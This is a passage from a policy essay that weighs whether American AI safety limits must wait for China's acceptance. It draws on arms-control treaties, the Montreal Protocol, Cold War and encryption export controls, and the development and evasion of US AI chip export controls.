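The rate of automated AI research is the hardest thing to verify. If China accepted Amodei's 60–90 day wait before a new model helps to build its successor, inspectors would have to know that no Chinese company was using the model internally for research during that time. From outside, that work could look much like any other programming. It might involve few people, produce nothing public for months, and use too little compute to show up in an audit. There is also no agreed unit for the speed of research. A cap on research compute would be more practical, but inspectors would then have to distinguish research from work for customers. Independent evaluators inside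 each company could probably do this, if the two countries could agree on people they both trusted with their most valuable secrets.

Washington has the most reason to demand matching limits from China when a rule would use up much of the US lead. Limits on automated research could do that, but they are also the limits Washington could check least well. Negotiators might do better to limit chips or large sites, even though these limits would affect research only indirectly.

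### Detection and the will to act

Governments also have to decide how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response, first requesting an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips, and partial penalties. This would reduce the risk of one faulty sensor ending an agreement, but it would also give a real violator more time.

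The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that Washington would respond firmly in any case. It says that in arms control, American officials tend to protect the negotiating process, are slow to act on violations, and still follow agreements that their opponents have stopped following. AI might be different, because American companies would gain from a finding that China had cheated and would press the government to act.

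The difficulty of verification may not be what prevents an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is about nuclear weapons, argues that two sides must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, say that good verification can itself help bring about an agreement. Both can be right, since a government may refuse to consider a limit partly because it sees no way to check the other side's compliance.

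Willingness to agree can also change faster than technology. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network, that the uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect. By the surveys' estimates, governments that suddenly wanted an agreement could start counting chips within a year, but it could take several more years to build a data centre that both sides trusted, or chips secure enough to report on themselves. To have either ready in time, governments would have to start work before they knew whether they would ever use it.

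## What past treaties between rivals show

Rivals have agreed to limits before, sometimes with inspectors and sometimes with no checks at all. Four questions about each case help show whether a safety rule has to wait for China. Did one side act first? Were the parties roughly equal? Could each see whether the other complied? What happened to the side that held back?

| Case | First move | Parity | Could compliance be seen? | The side that held back |
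|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | US offer, conditional on the others | US and Britain level, Japan at 60 per cent | Mostly, without inspectors | Weaker US position in the Pacific, though perhaps not because of the treaty |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | US pledge, conditional on the others | US ahead | Yes, from afar | Lost months in 1961, little after 1963 |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | US alone | Both had large programmes | No | Soviet cheating, no clear military loss |
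| Missile launchers and defences, 1972 | Neither | Roughly level | Launchers yes, warheads no | Neither held back much |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet Union, then US, deployed more | Soviet Union had more | Yes, with inspectors | Lacked missiles that China built |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | US and a few others alone | Not a military balance | Mostly, by sampling the air | Small cost |

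All of these negotiations ended in a treaty, but Coe and Vaynman found that few rivalries produce one. The list therefore shows what workable agreements have looked like, but not how often rivals reach them. One failure especially relevant to AI is the Baruch Plan for international control and inspection of atomic energy, which the United States proposed in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Moscow refused, as Time magazine's chronology of the test-ban talks records, and tested its own bomb three years later. The plan would have let Washington keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they built one. Chinese critics make much the same objection to Amodei's plan.

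### Battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold in six years and took almost a third of national spending, according to the historian John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. That November the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each navy should scrap or stop building.

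The United States made the first offer, but it would scrap nothing unless the others did too. President Harding privately told a journalist that America would race if they refused. Maurer stresses that the United States, which proposed stopping the race, was the country best able to afford one.

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size permitted.

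Japan accepted the lower number in exchange for Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American bases in Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet would then have had to cross the ocean without a strong base at the other end, which Maurer judges gave Japan dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for those bases anyway. In an April 1922 essay reproduced by Teaching American History (1922), an American naval critic complained that Japan had arrived seeking exactly this concession.

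The parties needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard and is hard to hide. To close loopholes, they barred each country from building a larger warship for an outsider than the treaty allowed its own navy, and from selling or giving its warships to another country's navy. An agreement on AI would need similar rules for chips that a company rents abroad.

The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build more of them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the ratio to cruisers. A second conference, in London in 1930, succeeded, but only after a fierce argument in Tokyo over a few percentage points. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through with the emperor's help. A gunman shot Hamaguchi weeks later, and the treaty's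 opponents gradually took over the Japanese navy.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of 1936. In a statement carried in a newspaper report on Papers Past, Japan called its inferior ratio under the treaty "so detrimental to our national prestige". It denied in its formal notice, published by the U.S. State Department, that it intended to expand its navy. After the treaty lapsed, Japan began building the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy.

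Historians disagree about whether the United States suffered for its restraint. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Dingman thinks the limits pushed American admirals to develop aircraft carriers, longer-range submarines and ways of fighting without forward bases, while Japan's admirals spent too much on giant battleships. Congress was also reluctant to build even the ships the treaty permitted. When the navy wanted new cruisers in 1925, Congress authorised eight but funded two. Without a treaty, Japan might well have ended up with a fleet more than three-fifths the size of the American one.

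A limit that fixed AI compute at today's American and Chinese shares would resemble the naval ratio, and China could come to resent it as Japan did. But Japan's civilian leaders accepted a smaller navy for more than a decade, because they couldn't afford to race and had gained security in their own region. Maurer thinks China's nuclear policy looks more like Japan's in the 1930s, when Japan wanted parity and had no domestic peace movement. In AI, the United States is closer to its position in 1921, with more chips and money than its rival. That gives it bargaining power if it is willing to offer China something for accepting the smaller share.

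### Nuclear tests

The long argument over nuclear testing was largely about inspections. According to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, the United States and Britain wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union preferred monitoring equipment placed outside a country's borders. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

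The two sides had meanwhile tried restraint without a treaty. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they negotiated. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of atmospheric tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests that month but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. It lost nearly eight months to a rival that had prepared in secret, although part of the delay was Kennedy's choice. This is evidence for distrusting informal pauses, and a government that joined one in AI would be wise to keep its next training run ready.

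In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance. Moscow insisted on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Baker and colleagues cite the response to that crisis as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate fairly quickly. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, a kind of conditional rule that Congress could adopt for AI. Within two months the three governments signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

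The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests because distant instruments could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the ban was a great success for public health but also made underground testing routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

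China and France refused to sign the treaty. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. The American and Soviet governments went ahead without the two countries and lost little, because they were far ahead of them and could still test underground. The United States and Britain extended their detection network to monitor the countries that had refused. The treaty now has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

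An AI agreement could also begin with what outsiders can see, such as public model releases. It might then have a similar defect, because developers could keep building more capable models out of sight. China is also not as far behind in AI as it was in nuclear weapons in 1963, so leaving it out of a strict limit would be riskier.

### Biological weapons

The clearest example of unilateral restraint is President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. The United States had a large programme and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. It destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

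Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the earlier game, the handicap G was small and the danger from American weapons depended only partly on what Moscow did, so the United States had a good reason to act alone.

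The renunciation made an international ban easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or storing biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

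This history offers evidence both for and against requiring that AI safety rules be acceptable to China. American restraint did not lead to Soviet restraint, and a treaty without checks gave a false picture of what Moscow was doing. But nobody has shown that the United States suffered a military disadvantage. If it had kept its weapons until the Soviet Union verifiably gave up its own, it would have accepted two more decades of accident risk for very little protection.

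In biology, as in AI, the same laboratory can serve civilian and military purposes, and a small team can do dangerous work. Commercial secrets also complicate inspection in both fields. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets and defensive research without catching cheats. But training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, so it is easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory. More importantly, Nixon renounced weapons that his generals hardly wanted, whereas American companies and the Pentagon very much want better AI. The precedent therefore supports a unilateral ban on, say, models that design pathogens, but it offers little evidence about a unilateral pause.

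### Missiles that satellites could count

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. In May 1972 the two countries signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defences to two sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors each.

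Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had acted first, and neither let inspectors in. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its launchers from them. Satellite monitoring worked well enough for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it.

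The freeze did not cover multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. The United States was also several years ahead in this technology and did not want to give up its lead. It put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, so the same number of launchers could reach 1,650 targets. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some of which eventually carried ten warheads each. By the end of the decade, American officials worried that these missiles could destroy U.S. silos in a first strike.

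The United States had thus excluded an advantage from the agreement, and its rival then made more use of it. Something similar could happen if Washington insisted that an AI agreement leave automated research unrestricted because American companies were ahead in it. Chinese companies would probably reach the same stage within months.

The freeze also caused a political problem because it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. American negotiators had accepted this because the United States led in warheads and bombers, but Congress responded by asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits. A fair trade of different advantages was evidently harder to defend at home than equal limits, and an American president who gave China a concession on compute would face the same difficulty.

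Amodei has suggested SALT as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but The New Indian Express objects that a rate of improvement can't be counted the way satellites count missiles. SALT is a better precedent for limits on chips or large data centres. Even there, the 1972 freeze shows that the amount of hardware can stay constant while what it does changes completely.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

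The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 followed a missile build-up by both sides. The Soviet Union began deploying new missiles aimed at western Europe in 1976. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in response, while offering to negotiate. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. They returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the resulting treaty required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

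The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This is good evidence for the view that only strength makes a rival negotiate, though the change of Soviet leader was at least as important. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and was far more willing to admit inspectors than earlier Soviet leaders.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, watched the destruction of missiles and lived beside one missile factory in each country. This worked partly because the treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one was evidence of a violation and inspectors did not have to check a count against a limit. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States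 left the treaty in August 2019.

The Trump administration gave Russian cheating as the legal reason for leaving the treaty, but it also pointed to China, which had never been a party and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. In the treaty's last years, therefore, the United States held back while Russia cheated and China was free to build. The handicap was limited, since the treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft. It also took roughly two decades to become serious, and during that time the treaty rid Europe of some of the most dangerous weapons of the Cold War.

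Outsiders could undermine an AI agreement much sooner. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It estimates that an American pause alone would gain only about six months.

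### China's record

In the 1960s China denounced both the test ban and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as attempts by the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It joined the NPT in March 1992. Joining required little of China, because the treaty recognises it as one of the five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. China had to promise not to help other countries get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

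The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required more of China. China had carried out about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban preserved a large American advantage in testing experience. China kept testing during the negotiations, finished its last series in July 1996, and signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

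China has also accepted international inspectors, who visit its declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China was an original party to the convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention applies the same rules to every member and lets none of them keep chemical weapons. China's refusal of American inspectors in a bilateral deal therefore doesn't mean it rejects all inspection.

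American officials now accuse China of carrying out a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of explosive in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the two governments have been discussing the charge quietly. CNN said China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it. In October 2026, a senior American official used the allegation to argue that nobody can verify a complete test ban. Ten tons is tiny for a nuclear test, so the case shows how much a ban depends on trust when violations can be small.

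China has consistently refused to join numerical limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and says the two larger powers must cut first. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, capped each at 1,550 deployed warheads. China has about 600 warheads in all, and the Pentagon projected in 2025 that it would have 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. A limit at China's present size would require deep American and Russian cuts, while a limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal.

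New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year, but Trump did not take up the offer (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). The day before the treaty expired, Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now impossible without China because its arsenal was growing so fast (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

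Washington applied the acceptability requirement to nuclear weapons when it gave up a limit on Russia, its largest nuclear rival, because China wouldn't accept one. It had serious reasons, since American planners must now deter two large arsenals and Russia had already suspended inspections. But China still did not join. Its Foreign Ministry said its forces were on a "totally different scale" and that it would not take part in disarmament talks "at this stage", according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*. None of the three countries now has a binding limit.

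Beijing has shifted its position slightly since then. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no limits and no date. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement did not repeat the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission could be a signal or merely a courtesy to his guests. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will give up 2,000.

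The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* looks for steps that China might accept. One is giving notice before missile launches. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily told Washington about long-range tests in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, which China is unlikely to reach even if it loads all its launchers. The limit would leave China plenty of room to grow, so accepting it would not mean accepting permanent inferiority.

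If Beijing approaches AI in the same way, it will be most open to rules that apply equally to everyone and least open to a freeze while it is behind. A common testing requirement would apply equally, and China might accept a cap on compute if it left room to grow, as the limit of 700 would. China may also delay signing until it has finished something it wants to do first, as it did with its last nuclear tests.

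China's approach to nuclear talks may not predict its approach to AI. The state owns its nuclear programme, whereas private companies build its AI and want foreign customers, and this difference may make Beijing more or less flexible. China has also broken off talks over unrelated disputes. Nuclear consultations with the United States began in November 2023, but China suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

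### Ozone and the price of China's accession

The Montreal Protocol resembles AI regulation in some ways, though it is not an arms treaty. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Private companies made CFCs, civilians used them, and every country suffered if some kept making or using them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

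The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when the science was still uncertain and most of Europe had done little. Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Substitutes were cheap, so companies lost little. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These unilateral measures reduced the damage but did not solve the problem, because American use of CFCs for other purposes kept growing, and so did production abroad.

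American CFC manufacturers at first opposed further rules. In 1986 their trade association backed an international limit, partly because it feared that Congress or the courts would impose stricter rules on American companies alone. DuPont, the largest producer, was also well placed to sell substitutes. The prospect of unilateral regulation thus helped win the industry's support for a treaty, whereas opponents of AI rules usually assume that acting alone makes a wider agreement less likely.

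The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from those countries, then stop selling the chemicals to them, and later stop importing their products that contained the chemicals. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

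China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Both planned to put refrigerators, which then used CFCs, in hundreds of millions of homes, and they argued that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer. In June 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. It started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

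The sum was small compared with the two countries' future demand for CFCs, so the money cannot have been the whole reason. Trade measures threatened their exports, and they could see that the old technology was becoming obsolete. Still, the fund addressed a specific objection, and the grace period let China take part without stopping its development.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was good but not perfect. From about 2013, monitoring stations detected more of the banned chemical CFC-11 than official figures could explain. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently used it to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again by 2019. The violators were private firms, and scientists caught them by sampling air in South Korea and Japan, a method that has no equivalent for AI training runs.

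MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, uses the same combination of rewards and pressure. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would allow sanctions against countries that stay out. For most countries, that could work much as it did in Montreal. China is a harder case because it is one of the two powers that would have to run the system. A small fund wouldn't buy its consent, but it might value access to safe American models or shared safety research. A grace period would be harder to offer. Giving China ten extra years on refrigerators did little harm to anyone else, but even one extra year on AI would be longer than most estimates of the American lead.

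### Firms, speed and substitutes

A government that signed an arms treaty could usually comply by cancelling its own weapons orders. To comply with an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing would have to bind companies through domestic law, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. Such laws give companies a reason to lobby for a treaty as well as against one. A developer that already tests its models carefully would gain from a rule that made its foreign competitors do the same.

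The pace of technical change is a more serious obstacle. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years, and missiles with multiple warheads went into service during them. If AI training methods became three times as efficient every year, as in the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 16 in that time. A compute limit chosen at the start of the talks would be out of date by the time the leaders signed the treaty.

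The naval treaty ran for 14 years, and there was little way to adjust its ratios except by holding another conference. The Montreal Protocol was better designed, because members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying a new agreement. They changed the 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the date for rich countries to 1996. An AI agreement could use the same method for its compute threshold, with a technical body proposing changes at least once a year. China would want a real vote in that body. Without one, it would fear that American experts could lower the threshold whenever Chinese companies got close to it.

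Whether a substitute existed made the largest difference to how much parties gave up by complying. Households lost almost nothing when their spray cans used a new propellant, but a navy that scrapped a battleship had no replacement for it. The United States banned CFC aerosols without waiting for other countries, but Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes would not scrap any battleships until Britain and Japan agreed to scrap theirs. Rules on AI testing and reporting are closer to the aerosol ban, because customers still get a model, perhaps a few weeks later, while a cap on training is closer to scrapping battleships.

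## What export controls on technology show

Export controls limit what a country's companies may sell abroad. The country can still make and use the product, so it usually gives up less than it would by scrapping battleships. But foreign competitors may take the customers its companies can no longer serve, just as they might benefit from a one-sided safety rule. Some American controls lasted long enough to show when this happens. Today's controls on AI chips also matter because Amodei and others rely on them to widen the lead that would let American companies follow safety rules without falling behind.

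### Cold War machinery

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on common lists of restricted goods, and each could veto another's request for an exception. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone.

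The common lists worked fairly well for computers. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. By the time the copies went into production in the early 1970s, IBM was selling the System/360's successor.

CoCom's most famous leak suggests that a few sales by one company can undo much of the restraint shown by everyone else. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controllers. The four largest machines cost about $17 million. By some American estimates, it would cost up to $30 billion to track Soviet submarines as well as before, though the submarines had already started to become quieter when the machines arrived.

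In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2 per cent of national output, and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. More than half of the $9.3 billion came from lost sales to other Western countries, where some buyers avoided American parts because of the paperwork.

The United States did worse when it acted without its allies. In December 1981 President Reagan stopped American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for a pipeline that would carry gas to western Europe. Caterpillar lost an order for 200 pipelaying machines, worth about $90 million, to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. European governments resisted when Reagan extended the ban to companies on their territory. He lifted it within a year, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

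### Encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Software companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher used spare time on about 120 computers to break the export version of Netscape's browser encryption in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so he could not have come close to breaking the 128-bit keys that Netscape sold to Americans.

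Foreign customers didn't have to accept the weak encryption in American exports. Brokat, a German company, sold European banks software that added strong encryption to American browsers. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Anyone could read the mathematics in published papers, and supporters of the free program PGP legally exported its code by printing it as a book.

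In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that export controls on encryption would cost the American economy $35–96 billion over five years. Nobody could test the forecast, because in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption of any strength. American companies still dominated software, so the damage was probably limited, but only because the government relaxed the controls fairly early.

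The controls also did some harm in the United States. Many companies preferred to sell one version worldwide, so Americans sometimes got the weak export version too. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade keys.

### Satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed just after launch. The American companies Loral and Hughes had helped Chinese engineers investigate launch failures. Congress feared their advice would improve Chinese missiles, so from March 1999 it required the State Department to license commercial satellites as munitions. The change applied to sales to allies as well as to China, and even small parts could need a licence.

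European manufacturers took advantage of it. The Franco-Italian company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005. (An American supplier later admitted that it had sold controlled components that ended up in such satellites.)

Published estimates of the American share of the commercial satellite market range from 63 to 83 per cent before 1999 and from 25 to 50 per cent in the mid-2000s. The sources count different things, but all of them show a large fall. The cause is disputed. Demand collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2000–01, European companies were improving anyway, and a few large orders can change the share substantially in any year. When the Commerce Department surveyed the space industry in the early 2010s, companies attributed $1–2 billion of lost sales over four years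 to export controls, a serious loss but much smaller than the fall in market share suggests. In 2013 Congress let the president relax the controls but kept the ban on sales to China.

### Whether other suppliers joined

The main difference between these cases is whether customers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Computers stayed scarce in the Soviet Union because nearly every country that made good ones belonged to CoCom. Pipelaying machines, encryption and satellites all had capable foreign suppliers that didn't join the controls, so the United States lost sales without denying the other side much. Ease of copying also mattered, because a milling machine has to cross a border, while anyone could reproduce an encryption method from a printed page.

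By this standard, an American safety rule that delayed a model by a week or two should do American companies little harm, because the obvious alternatives are Chinese models that are several months behind. A rule that let those models become the best available would be much more like the satellite controls. A safety rule also has an advantage over the satellite controls, because Washington can apply it to foreign models sold in the United States, whereas it couldn't make European companies follow American licensing rules.

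### How the chip controls developed

The controls of October 2022 barred sales to China of AI chips above set levels of processing power and connection speed. They also covered tools for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise much like its best chips. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed test and banned both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory, making it useful for running models.

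Washington had learned to get other supplier countries to join its controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and the first Trump administration had persuaded the Netherlands to block their sale to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict other chipmaking tools. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024.

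Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the allied controls had come too slowly to prevent stockpiling and still let Chinese factories buy parts and servicing, and that American toolmakers had lost business to allied ones as a result. A partial coalition can therefore reproduce some of the satellite problem.

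Policy on chips has since changed direction several times:

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the best AI chips and many chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the stronger H200 case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff |
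| November 2026 | Requires licences for renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so allowing its export was a large concession. The January rule limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and required outside testing of the chips and checks on buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The head of the export-control office, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

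China then limited its own purchases. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in five or six weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

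Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, had resigned the week before. He was back by 23 November with Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). KJZZ reports that Trump wants China to get only "older chips", though he told reporters he could accept selling none. In the same week, he suggested on Fox News that China might get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

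### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them. An October 2023 rule stopped exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't plainly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on chips rented this way.

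The November 2026 rule targets this business. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ run, so the limit is far below what frontier training needs. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also counts linked data centres together, which should stop a company from combining 14 smaller rentals to get 10,000 chips. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

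The rule may not survive. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill giving it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it had none. The administration is also divided. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

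Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled those chips or rented them legally.

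### How much computing power the controls deny China

Estimates of the American lead in computing power are uncertain, and two from Anthropic differ widely. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American companies probably produced 100 times as many, which together imply a lead in production of up to 400 to one. Five months later Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a lead for Nvidia of 25 to one, and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimates cover different years and companies, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

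Even the smaller production advantage is much larger than the nine-to-one advantage in total compute that Parrack uses. China's AI industry therefore probably still runs mostly on foreign chips that it bought legally, smuggled or rented.

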